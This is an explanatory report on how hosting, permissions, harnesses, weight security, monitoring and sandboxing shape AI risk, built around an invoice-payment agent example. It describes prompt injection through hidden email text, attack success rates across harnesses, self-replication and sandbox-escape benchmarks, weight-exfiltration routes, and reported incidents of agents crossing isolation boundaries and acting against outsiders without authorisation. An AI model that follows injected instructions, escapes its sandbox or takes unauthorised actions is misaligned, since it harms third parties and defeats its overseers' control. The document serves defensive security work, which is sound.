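# Engineering choices that shape AI risk: hosting, data access, monitoring and human control

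## Why the same model can be safe in one system and dangerous in another

An AI system consists of a trained model and what people build around it: the computer it runs on, the data it receives, the programs that act on its output, the records those programs keep, and the staff who watch the system and can step in. These surrounding parts largely determine how much harm a mistake or an attack can do, though public debate about AI risk mostly concerns what the model can do and how it behaves in tests.

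Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University made this point in a March 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*. They compared trying to make a model that nobody can misuse to trying to make a computer that nobody can misuse. Safety engineers draw a similar distinction. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) defines "downstream" safety as the safety of a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes road layout, speed limits and weather. "Upstream" safety concerns the model apart from any particular use, for instance whether it could evade human control. Traditional safety engineering is downstream work, while research on the most advanced language models has typically been upstream.

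### What turns a model into an agent

A model is a trained network that turns input into output. Its weights, the numbers that make it up, are stored in files, and anyone with a copy can run it. By itself, a model only produces text or other data. It can write an instruction to send an email or make a payment, but it cannot carry out that instruction.

Other software has to do the rest. The harness is the software that runs the model in a loop, carries out the actions it asks for and returns the results. Each function that the model can call in this way is a tool: a search, a database query, a payment. An agent is a model in a harness that pursues a task over several steps by using tools. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, describe the loop as plan, act and observe. The model produces a plan for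 getting further with the task, the harness turns the next step into a real action, and the outcome goes back to the model as new input, after which the cycle starts again. For Reid and colleagues a system without this loop is not an agent at all. (They use a separate word, scaffold, for the software that connects particular tools and memory. In the wider and simpler usage it is part of the harness.)

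The loop usually adds whatever a tool returns to the model's input. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this added text can influence all the reasoning that follows. The company's instructions and a stranger's email end up in the same stream of text. This makes prompt injection possible, in which the agent reads content with hidden instructions and follows them as if its user had given them.

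What the agent can do after such a mishap depends on its permissions, meaning what the surrounding system allows it to do, regardless of what the model outputs. A spending limit in the payment software is a permission, but a sentence in the agent's instructions such as "never pay more than €5,000" is not, because the model may not follow it. An old rule in computer security for setting such limits, called least privilege, is to give a program only the access its current task needs.

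### One model, two jobs

For example, a company that buys parts from a few hundred suppliers might use a model to summarise their emails. The harness passes each new email to the model and puts the summary in a daily digest, which a clerk reads before paying the invoices by hand.

A year later the company gives the same model more to do, without changing its weights. When an invoice arrives by email, the model requests the matching order, and the harness retrieves it from the order database. The model compares the quantities and prices on the invoice with those on the order. If they agree, it requests a payment, and the harness enters one in the payment software.

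Suppose a fraudster sends an email with hidden text saying a supplier has changed banks, and the model acts on it. In the summarising system, the false account number appears in the digest, and the fraudster gets money only if the clerk believes it. In the payment system, a payment to the false account is in the queue a few seconds later, and if nobody has to approve it, the money is sent.

Suppose that 200 such emails arrive in a year, the model follows one in a hundred, and the average invoice is €40,000. The model then goes wrong twice a year in either system. If the clerk checks changes of account by telephone and catches nine in ten, the summariser leads to 0.2 wrong payments a year, an expected loss of €8,000. The payment agent, with no check after it, makes two wrong payments and loses €80,000. The likelihood of harm is ten times higher with the agent, although the model's error rate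 is the same. Design also affects severity. A €5,000 cap in the payment software would limit the loss from the same two errors to €10,000, but the agent could then not pay most of the company's invoices. A payment tool that accepts only accounts already in the supplier register would stop this fraud altogether, but not a duplicate payment to a genuine supplier.

The summariser can also cause harm. Its summaries can mislead, and if its harness lets it open web addresses or send mail, confidential prices could leak outside the company. *The risk of an AI system*, a member's post on the European Commission discussion platform Futurium, describes a similar series of cases in which the same model summarises internal notes, ranks job applicants, or triggers financial actions in a company's business software. The main risk is lost time in the first case, discrimination in the second, and direct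 financial loss in the third.

### Criticality, access and permissions

Two recent schemes classify these differences. Both address loss of control, but their categories also apply to less serious failures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. According to the report, this requires a system with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity. The report identifies three factors in the environment. Criticality is the importance of the systems or processes the AI interacts with. Access covers the resources and channels through which it can affect the world, such as an internet connection or external tools. Permissions are its authorisations to take specific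 actions, such as running code or starting a financial transaction. In the report's example, an agent with access to cloud computing infrastructure has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks.

Applied to the company, the factors come out as follows.

| Factor | Email summariser | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality | A digest for the clerk | The company's money and accounts |
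| Access | Incoming supplier emails | Emails, order database, payment software |
| Permissions | Read emails, write a summary | Read emails and orders, enter payments |

The *Loss of Control Playbook* from Apollo Research (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar scheme for a practical reason. Researchers disagree about which capabilities could lead to loss of control, and at what level, so policymakers who wait for an answer have nothing to act on. But deployers can already decide the deployment context, affordances and permissions.

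Deployment context here means both the environment and the use case, because systems in the same environment can carry different risks. An AI system that transliterates archive documents for the military and one that works in a targeting system share an environment, but only the latter is a high-stakes deployment. The two systems in the invoice example are likewise in the same finance department. Affordances are the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world, roughly what Bengio and colleagues call access. Stix and colleagues distinguish affordances from permissions, using the example of a system that can technically reach a social media site and read posts but isn't authorised to publish any. They advise checking whether the task needs each affordance, considering every action it makes possible, including unintended ones, and using permissions to narrow it. For example,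 the payment agent needs a mailbox connection to read invoices, but an ordinary connection may also allow it to send, forward and delete emails, which the task doesn't require.

### The control loop

Safety engineers consider records and people as well as barriers. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies their approach to AI. A controller makes decisions and issues commands, and an actuator transmits them to the controlled process, which has to stay within certain limits. A sensor returns information about the state of that process. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) draws the commands as arrows pointing down and the feedback as arrows pointing up. On this view, an accident is a loss of control, and it can happen even when every component works as designed.

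In the invoice example, the controlled process is the agent with its tools and the payments it enters. The controllers are the clerk, the finance manager and the engineer who maintains the harness. Their actuators include the pause button, the withdrawal of a password and, in an emergency, the power switch. Their sensor is the record of what the agent read, requested and did. Hosting, permissions and isolation limit the controlled process in advance, so the controllers do not have to catch every problem. Hosting also determines whether the company's own off switch works on the machine that runs the model. An automated monitor checks the record, which the controllers do not have time to read in full, and can pause the agent. Channels to other agents or outside systems let those systems influence the process, and let the process affect them, in ways the controllers may never see.

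The loop also includes the controller's process model, which is how the person in charge understands the system she controls. If the clerk believes that the agent still only summarises emails, an alarm about payments will not make sense to her. Barrett and colleagues list four ways control actions go wrong, and each has a counterpart here: nobody stops a fraudulent payment; somebody halts the agent without cause and suppliers go unpaid; the stop comes after the bank has settled the payment; or the pause ends before anyone has found the fault. Even a correct command may fail if it never reaches the process or the process does not carry it out.

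Timing is the hardest of these. Barrett and colleagues note that when an AI system acts much faster than its human controller, the controller may have to act on predictions because reacting would be too late. For example, an agent might enter fifty payments while the clerk reads one email. This difference in speed is the strongest practical argument for limits that work without the clerk's intervention.

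### How far the model decides the matter

A serious objection is that a model's surroundings become secondary if the model is capable enough or behaves badly enough. The invoice example multiplied the model's error rate by the chance that an error does damage and by the size of the damage, as if the model affected only the error rate. A highly capable model might affect all three, by finding a way past the limits or by persuading someone to lift them. Stix and colleagues concede both possibilities for future systems, and expect their framework to serve for now and the near future but perhaps not in the longer run. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether anyone could build an effective control structure for a superhuman AI. The concern also applies to present systems. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident in July 2026 in which agents in an internal OpenAI evaluation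 crossed their isolation boundaries and ran unauthorised code on the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Measurements from 2026 support both views. In *HarnessRisk*, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran 128 simulated office and software tasks three times in each combination of model and harness. Each task had a malicious instruction planted in material the agent had to process, and another model judged the outcomes. For the four models tested in all three harnesses, the attack succeeded in the following percentage of runs:

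| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 37.3 | 65.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7 | 12.6 | 23.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9 | 55.2 | 65.6 |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2 | 26.8 | 14.8 |

GLM-5.2 was more than four times as easy to subvert in OpenClaw as in Nanobot, although it completed 93% to 97% of its legitimate tasks in all three harnesses. It was the safest of the four models in Nanobot but third in OpenClaw, so a ranking of models means little without the harness. The choice of model still matters more than the choice of harness. The safest and least safe models in the same harness differ by 43 to 51 percentage points, while changing the harness shifts any one model's result by 16 to 42 points.

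*ActBench* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a sharper contrast of the same kind. Attack success ranged from 10.1% to 94.4% across 15 models in the same harness, but only from 73.7% to 94.4% across six harnesses running the same model. The shared top value suggests that the harness comparison used one of the more vulnerable models, which would limit how much a harness could help. Consistent with this, Feng and colleagues report that the choice of harness affects the safety of stronger models more, while weaker models stay vulnerable in every harness.

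None of these figures measures the effect of withholding a payment tool, which is what separates the summariser from the payment agent. The benchmarks compare harnesses on tasks for which the agent has the tools it needs, so they measure how well a harness protects an agent that is able to do harm. An agent without a payment tool has an attack success rate of zero on payments, unless it can obtain such a tool by another route. The opposing view is right about that exception. In today's ordinary deployments, however, it mostly looks reasonable to assume that the agent cannot do this. The deployer can also change tools and permissions in an afternoon, while nobody can change the model's character that quickly.

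A well-behaved model does not replace such limits. In OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 explicitly identified a security risk in 92.2% of runs, but the attack still succeeded in 54.7%, so at least 46.9% of runs involved both. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), which tests agents with risky third-party add-ons, reports that the model mainly affects whether the agent recognises a risk and finds a safer way, while the constraints in the harness determine whether it can stop a risky task. The essay *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues, correctly on this evidence, that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the deployment.

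The vendor's safety tests of the model do not cover the company's payment agent. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), which compared base models with the research agents built on them, recommends testing the assembled agent and retesting it whenever the model, its instructions, its tools or the logic that connects them change. By that standard, the company created a new and untested system when it moved from summaries to payments, even though the model was the same.

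## Where the model runs and whether it can move

The company with the payment agent has to decide separately where to run the model and where to run the harness, because the two need not share a computer. The model needs a machine with enough memory for its weights, often in a distant data centre. The harness is an ordinary program that can run on a laptop, on a server in the finance department or on a rented machine. The two exchange text over the network, so an agent that seems to run on the clerk's laptop may have only its harness there.

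The harness's location largely determines what the agent can reach, since the machine running the harness holds the passwords and makes the tool calls. The model's location determines who else can read the text it processes, and who can change the model or switch it off.

Each end also has its own off switch. If the clerk closes the harness, the model gets no more requests from the company and does no more work for it. If the model's operator cuts the connection, the harness keeps running and does whatever its engineer programmed it to do. It may fail closed, meaning it stops when a safeguard is unavailable, or it may switch to a backup model that nobody has tested with payments. Neither switch cancels payments already in the queue.

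### Four hosting arrangements

Many companies use a model through its provider's API (application programming interface), a connection through which one program sends requests to another. The model runs on machines that the provider owns or rents. A company can also use a model through its account with a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft. The cloud company runs the model, and the customer gets an access point with its own network and logging settings, but usually no copy of the weights. If the model is open-weight, meaning its developer has published the weights, the company can download them and host the model on its own or rented servers. Small models can also run on-device, such as on a laptop or phone.

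| | Provider's API | Customer's cloud account | Self-hosted open weights | On-device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | Provider and its data-centre suppliers | Cloud company, by agreement with the developer | The company, and anyone else who downloads them | Whoever has the device, sometimes in encrypted form |
| Who can see prompts and outputs | Company and provider | Company and cloud company; the developer if the contract allows | Company, and possibly the owner of a rented machine | User, and the app's maker if the app reports back |
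| Who can update the model | Provider | Developer and cloud company | Company | Maker of the app or device, when it connects |
| Who can throttle or revoke it | Provider, at once | Cloud company or developer | Company, for its own copy only | Maker, if the device connects; user, by deleting it |

Contracts can change some of these entries. For example, a provider may promise to delete prompts after a day, although its machines normally still have to process them in readable form.

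Updates matter for the payment agent because the company tested it with one version of the model. If the provider replaces the model, the agent can get better or worse even if the company changes nothing. Some providers let customers request a fixed version, which postpones the change until the provider retires that version. If the company hosts the weights itself, the model and its faults stay the same until the company replaces the weights.

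A model hosted in a customer's cloud account can keep much of its developer's protection. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report on how the company protects its Claude models, describes the same real-time filters in every hosting environment, though slower forms of monitoring differ in some technical details. Anthropic also requires its hosting partners to log access, have several people review code, keep Anthropic's systems separate from others, and guard against insider threats.

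A cloud host is one more organisation that could lose the weights or take them. The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic's promise to withstand corporate espionage teams covers teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. This is an interpretation of the promise, not evidence of a theft, but the problem is real because whoever runs the machine usually has ways to read its memory.

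In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) looked for ways in which people outside the AI companies could detect systems operating beyond human control. They compared agents hosted in a company's cloud, agents built into online software, hybrids and fully local agents, and found that outsiders can see less of hybrid agents than of cloud agents, and least of local ones. They judged network traffic to the companies that run models to be the most reliable place to look, because the most capable models run at a small number of cloud providers. An agent with a local open-weight model sends no such traffic. Their conclusions rest on a literature review and 14 expert interviews, and nobody has yet tried the method on a confirmed case.

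### What self-hosting gains and gives up

If the company hosts an open-weight model on its own servers, supplier emails with prices and account numbers stay there, and no provider can cut off the agent on the last day of the quarter. But the company loses the provider's monitoring, and nobody outside can withdraw the model if it is faulty. With an API, the provider can monitor use and withdraw a faulty model, but it also receives the emails and can cut off the agent.

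How much protection the company loses by self-hosting depends on what the provider monitors for. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate models that read inputs and outputs in real time and block certain content. At their launch in May 2025, these targeted only help with biological weapons. Slower programs reviewed the traffic afterwards, and Anthropic aimed to close newly discovered ways around its filters within days to weeks. None of this would catch a false supplier account. The monitoring mainly protects the public from the provider's customers, so self-hosting removes more protection from the public than from the company.

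That could change as providers study patterns across customers. A provider might see the same hidden text arrive at fifty companies in a week, while each company sees only one fraudulent email. By January 2027, Anthropic aims to have a system that investigates misuse across many users with little or no human involvement, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of its products.

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot recall them. It can take down the download page or change the licence, but existing copies still work. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, explains that cheap techniques can remove a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, and that whoever runs the model can switch off any monitor that came with it. The developer cannot fix a weakness in copies it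 does not host. It can publish a better version, but people exploiting the weakness have no reason to install it.

An accidental release has the same effect. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites are about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. The report's advice does not cover openly released models, because guarding one copy achieves nothing when anybody can download another.

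Developers have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of models by filtering their training data. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked well and selectively for open-weight protein models, but that the protection might not survive fine-tuning (further training on new data), which anyone with the weights can do.

Open-weight models are also getting closer to the best closed ones. In tests of cyber skills, AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The smaller gap makes self-hosting more attractive because the company gives up less capability than before. It also shortens the time during which a dangerous skill is available only through services that someone can monitor and withdraw. AISI calls this delay an adaptation buffer, because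 governments and defenders can use it to prepare.

Hosting the model in-house does little to stop the fraudulent invoice, because the harness still receives the same payment request and enters the same payment. The company also becomes responsible for securing the model, and RAND's *How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk* lists self-hosted and open-weight deployments without strong isolation among the common failures. A company without engineers to do that work may well be safer using a provider's API, even though this sends its emails outside its own systems.

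### Confidential computing and attestation

The company might want to rent a machine for its model without letting the machine's owner read its supplier emails. Ordinary encryption protects the emails on the disk and on the network, but the machine must decrypt them to process them, and an administrator could then read them from memory. Confidential computing prevents this with an enclave, a protected area whose memory the processor keeps encrypted, so the operating system and the administrator see only scrambled data. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* includes confidential computing among the basic protections for AI systems.

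The company cannot inspect the rented processor, so it needs proof that the enclave exists and runs the right software. Attestation supplies that proof. Details differ between manufacturers, but the procedure is roughly this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in each processor and issues a certificate with which others can verify signatures made with that key.
2. When the enclave starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software loaded into it. Changing a single character of the software changes the fingerprint.
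3. The company's harness sends the enclave a random number that it has never used before.
4. The processor signs a statement containing the fingerprint, the random number and a new encryption key whose secret half never leaves the enclave.
5. The harness checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and the fingerprint against the software that the company approved. It also checks the random number, in case somebody is replaying an old statement.
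6. If everything matches, the harness encrypts the email so that only the enclave can read it. If anything differs, it sends nothing.

Large models usually do most of their computation on graphics processors, which have to support the same protection. Otherwise the data would leave the enclave unprotected on its way to the graphics processor.

A developer can also use attestation to check a customer's machine before letting a closed model run on it. The developer delivers encrypted weights and releases the decryption key only to an enclave that runs approved software. The customer's emails stay on the premises, and the customer cannot easily copy the weights. If the enclave has to renew its permission every week, the developer can also withdraw the model by refusing to renew it. This eases the trade-off between self-hosting and using an API, although the customer must accept that the developer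 can stop a program on the customer's own server.

Attestation proves which software is running, but a flawed program gets as valid a signature as a sound one. Running a model inside an enclave doesn't make it any less likely to follow hidden instructions in an email. The hardware can also be attacked. RAND lists physical attacks on secure hardware among the ways to steal weights, along with side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as a chip's timing or radiation. The experts it consulted disagreed widely about how feasible side-channel attacks are.

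A related technique checks whether a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights, which could reveal that an intruder had swapped or altered the model. In October 2026 Anthropic reported a prototype that does this for its live service. While developing it, the company began signing all model text in its internal traffic, which exposed one rare, harmless fault.

### Three kinds of mobility

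People say an AI system has "escaped" or "copied itself" to describe events that call for different remedies. In some cases, a thief, a careless employee or an AI agent may copy the model's weights to another computer. Whoever controls that computer can then run the model without the developer's filters.

An agent may move without its weights if its harness starts on another machine, or keeps running on one after the task is over. A harness can be a small program, and with a valid API key (the password for the provider's service), it can call the same remote model from almost anywhere. The provider can stop this agent by cancelling the key. If the agent has instead downloaded open weights and runs on those, there is no key to cancel, and somebody has to find the machine to stop it.

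An agent's memory and credentials can also move to another system while its weights and harness stay in place. For example, one agent might save its notes and passwords in a file that an agent on another system later loads. The second agent then has the first one's access and may also inherit its mistakes.

Bollinger and colleagues expect theft of weights to become a less central concern, and what an agent does with API access to matter more, because capability increasingly comes from the computing power a model uses while it runs. This is plausible for the largest models, which need expensive hardware to run, but less convincing for thieves who can afford that hardware. RAND gives a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Someone with stolen weights pays only the running cost.

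### Limits on traffic out of the weight store

Large model weights are harder to steal because they take longer to copy. RAND's 2024 report put the most capable models in the range of terabytes. If the outbound connection from where the weights are stored is limited to 10 megabits a second, copying one terabyte (eight trillion bits) takes about 9.3 days. The table gives the times for a one-terabyte model and a small 20-gigabyte model at several speed limits.

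| Limit on outbound traffic | 1 terabyte | 20 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 2.7 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 27 minutes |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 4.4 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 1.9 days |

The delay helps only if someone notices the copying in time. Anthropic therefore combines its limits on egress, the traffic that leaves an environment, with software that monitors for unusual bandwidth use and can block it. In 2025 it called these limits preliminary, but expected to eventually make them tight enough that a thief who had broken into its systems would still struggle to get the weights out undetected. The limits also had the unplanned benefit of making the company find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

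A provider has to send customers the model's answers, so its limit on outgoing data can't be lower than those answers require. Suppose a provider answers a billion requests a day with a thousand bytes each. Its legitimate output is a terabyte a day, or about 93 megabits a second on average. A limit at that level would let a thief send out the whole model in a day, but only by displacing every customer's answer, and customers would complain within minutes. A thief who used only 1% of the capacity would attract less attention but need 100 days. The spare capacity that a provider keeps for busy hours is more dangerous, because a thief can use it at night without delaying anyone.

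The limit also has to cover every route by which data can leave. Ten connections capped at 10 megabits a second each can together carry 100 megabits a second, and someone could bypass the network by carrying out a disk. The limit also doesn't protect knowledge that takes up little space. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the methods and design know-how behind advanced models, some of which a person could pass on in a brief conversation.

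Outbound traffic can also reveal other problems. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July 2026, during a routine test of cyber skills. The investigation found that some agents under test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Isolating a running agent includes limiting what it may send, which serves a different purpose from limits on the weight store.

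### RAND's five security levels for weights

How much protection a model needs depends on who might try to steal it. RAND's 2024 report defined five security levels by the attackers that a system at each level can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try the same attack on everybody |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
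| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable state institutions in their top-priority operations |

Each level includes the measures of those below it. At SL2, the organisation keeps the weights on servers, never on employees' own devices, and tracks copies. At SL3, fewer people have access, and they must work through software that hinders copying. At SL4, the weight store is isolated, and hardware enforces the limit on outbound traffic, so an intruder who controls the software cannot raise it. SL4 also requires confidential computing "when available".

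RAND interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to steal model weights. It assigned each countermeasure to the lowest security level whose attackers could realistically use the method it stops. The experts agreed more about weaker attackers than about the states that SL4 and SL5 are meant to defend against, so the basis for those two levels is less certain. RAND presented its lists as a starting point for security teams, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime.

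Developers have since reported some progress. In 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 new security controls for its most capable model. An employee who wanted access to the weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expired automatically. The standard covered most of the attackers in SL3. It excluded insiders who had or could request access to systems that process the weights, which is a large exception because SL3 is largely about insiders.

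thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on Anthropic's revised policy of February 2026, reports that the policy now requires protection against insider threats and that its recommendations for the whole industry name SL4. Recommending a level to the industry is not the same as having reached it.

Complete isolation has proved harder. An air-gapped network has no connection to any other, which removes the problem of outbound traffic but makes it harder to do research and serve customers. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much such security would reduce productivity, and it planned to run models for use in isolated environments soon. It had not focused on comparable physical security. This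 is all the company's own account, which withholds some details to avoid helping attackers.

Practice elsewhere may lag well behind. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says developers sometimes still keep model weights on researchers' laptops. That would not meet SL2 on RAND's list.

### Agents that start or persist on other machines

*RepliBench*, which Black, Stickland and colleagues developed for AISI, tests the abilities an agent would need to set up a copy of itself. The agent would have to acquire money or computing power, get a model's weights out of the system where they are stored, install the copy on other computers and keep it from being removed. The tasks are simplified versions of real actions, such as buying computing power from a cloud provider.

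In AISI's results from December 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded in less than 5% of attempts on 11 of these tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded in more than 60%. The leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there. AISI judged them unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent has to complete the whole sequence undetected.

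The sequence matters because an agent that passed each of four stages 60% of the time, independently, would complete all four in only about 13% of attempts. The true figure could be lower, because the later stages are harder, or higher, because an undetected agent can try again. An agent that uses an open-weight model can also skip stealing the weights, since it can download them.

These results are old by the standards of the field. In November 2026, AISI's index of its work listed no newer result on self-replication, but it reported that the length of cyber tasks models can complete alone was doubling every few months. The 60% figure therefore probably understates what current models can do. At the end of 2025, AISI had no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously. Judging by AISI's summary, the July 2026 incident did not involve replication, but the agents did act against outsiders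 without authorisation.

Single-use machines make persistence harder. For each batch of invoices, the company starts a fresh virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one, from a clean master copy. After the harness processes the batch, the company saves the records elsewhere and deletes the machine, along with any program that the agent installed or that a fraudster installed through it. SL3 includes a weaker version of this, in which staff frequently compare a permanent machine with a clean reference copy.

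Deleting the machine does not remove anything the agent has already put elsewhere, such as a program running on another server, a scheduled task in an online service or a file on a shared drive. If the login it used remains valid, the agent may still have access to those systems. The master copy also needs protection, because any fault in it reappears when the machine is rebuilt each morning.

### Memory and credentials that travel

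The payment agent keeps a file of notes so that it does not have to relearn everything on each new machine. The file records that one supplier always splits its invoices in two, and it includes the agent's login for a website where another supplier publishes its price list. The company later builds a purchasing agent and gives it a copy of the file to save time. The purchasing agent can now log in to that website, although nobody decided that it should have access.

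A fraudster can use the same route by hiding an instruction in an email that gets the agent to note that a supplier has changed banks. The note is in a file outside the machine, so it survives when the machine is cleaned or deleted and misleads the next agent that reads it.

The company can keep the useful part of the file and drop the rest. Notes about invoice formats may move to the purchasing agent once a person has read them, but the agent should get account numbers from the supplier register every time. The notes should not contain passwords. A separate program can instead give each new machine a temporary login that expires when the batch is finished, so a copy of it won't work the next day. Anthropic's employees similarly get access to weights for a limited period.

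## Isolating the agent from files, networks and other machines

The fresh virtual machine that the company starts for each batch of invoices is a simple sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. The payment agent needs one because it also runs code. When a supplier sends an unusual spreadsheet, the model writes a short program to extract the figures, and the harness runs it. Nobody at the company reads the program first, and a fraudster may have influenced it by hiding instructions in the spreadsheet.

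Rules in the harness offer little protection here, because the harness can check a tool call before carrying it out but cannot monitor what a program does once the call has started it. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, which the company's security testers published in January 2026, therefore recommends setting the limits in the operating system. Limits set there apply to every program the agent starts, no matter how the agent starts it.

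### The layers of a sandbox

The most basic layer of isolation separates the agent from the host, the real computer it runs on. A container gives a program its own view of files and running processes, but it shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices. A flaw in that kernel may let the program reach the host and every other container on it. A virtual machine has its own kernel and simulated hardware. A program that takes over this kernel controls only the virtual machine. To reach the host, it must also exploit a flaw in the software that simulates the hardware. Lightweight versions called microVMs keep the separate kernel but leave out most of the simulated hardware, so they start quickly.

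NVIDIA recommends a separate kernel but does not make it mandatory. The payment agent should have one because it opens files from strangers, and a few seconds of start-up time do not matter when processing invoices. Research on how well containers hold against agents is still new. In March 2026, AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which it calls the first systematic benchmark for this.

Resource limits cap the processor time, memory, disk space and running time the agent can use. They stop ordinary accidents, such as a program that loops forever or an attachment that unpacks until it fills the disk. They also leave less time for an attack. Suppose the agent processes a batch of 50 invoices at 20 seconds each, or about 17 minutes, and the company ends every run after 30 minutes. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the faster of two models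 that took over a well-defended simulated company network needed a median of 15.4 hours. A 30-minute run is far too short for that, though a weaker network could fall much sooner. An agent that can save its progress can also continue the attack in the next run.

File rules determine what the agent can read, change or delete. NVIDIA makes two mandatory. The agent must not write outside its workspace (the folder set aside for its task), and it must not write to configuration files, even inside the workspace. Configuration files often specify which helper programs the harness starts, and those programs may run outside the sandbox. NVIDIA therefore wants no "approve" button for changes to these files and says anyone who needs to change one should edit it by hand.

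Rules about reading files tend to be looser than rules about writing them. NVIDIA only recommends blocking reads outside the workspace. GitLab, a software development platform, offers a sandbox for agents that run on its customers' servers. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, these agents can write in only two folders, but the default read rule blocks just one folder, where login keys are kept. A list of permitted files protects more than a list of forbidden ones because it also blocks access to files its writer didn't think of.

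An agent can also learn things from the sandbox itself. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment in which it ran the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform, with some initial countermeasures. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. In the company's case, a fraudster could use the clerk's name and the usual payment days to write a convincing email.

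Network rules determine which other machines the agent can contact. The safer kind is an allowlist, which blocks every connection except those to listed destinations. NVIDIA's remaining mandatory control is an allowlist, because an agent that can contact any site can send data out or give an outsider remote control of the machine. Looking up the address behind a website's name can also carry data out, so NVIDIA advises restricting these lookups to trusted servers.

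The company already deletes the machine after each batch. NVIDIA points out that this also stops code, business data and passwords from building up on it. If a run looks suspicious, the engineer would do better to freeze the machine instead and keep it as evidence.

### Grades of enforcement

Two sandboxes can have the same layers but differ greatly in how hard they are to get around. The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, a community project published in March 2026 and still under review, grades that difficulty. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion article by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes how the taxonomy works. Each of seven layers gets a score for strength from 0 to 4: separation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control of actions, and records. The right-hand column applies the scale to the payment agent's network access.

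| Strength | What enforces the limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The agent can connect to any site |
| 1 | A convention that programs in the sandbox can ignore | A setting directs traffic through the company's filter, but a program that ignores the setting connects directly |
| 2 | Software that programs in the sandbox cannot bypass, but an operator can reconfigure | A firewall outside the virtual machine permits four destinations, and an engineer can edit the list |
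| 3 | The kernel, irreversibly once the limit applies | The kernel refuses other connections until the program ends |
| 4 | The structure of the system: the protected resource does not exist in the sandbox | The virtual machine has no network device, and the company passes invoices in and payment requests out as files |

An instruction to the agent such as "do not use the internet" has a strength of 1 at best. Going from a strength of 2 to 3 matters mainly if an attacker gets the engineer's password. The attacker could then rewrite the firewall's list but could not lift a kernel limit on a program that is already running.

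The strongest limit is not always usable. The taxonomy also scores granularity, or how finely a limit can distinguish between cases. Running the agent on a machine without a network device allows no such distinctions. It blocks access to the order database along with everything else on the network, so somebody has to build another way to get orders in.

The taxonomy also sets minimum scores for particular threats. It counts data theft as addressed only if the file, network and credential layers all score at least 2, so a strong virtual machine does not make up for a password left inside it. Because no single product does well on every layer, the taxonomy recommends combining products and taking the best score at each layer. This is sound if the products are all switched on and cover the same programs.

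The project has scored 26 products, but it based nearly all the scores on documentation rather than testing. It supplies a program that buyers can use to check a sandbox themselves. According to TechRadar, the scores also leave out what happens after containment fails and how quickly a person finds out.

### Reach through permitted services

An allowlist names the services an agent may contact, but those services may connect to other systems. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) explains that a program that can take over a permitted service can also reach whatever that service can reach. Often the program does not have to take over the service, because the service is designed to act on other systems.

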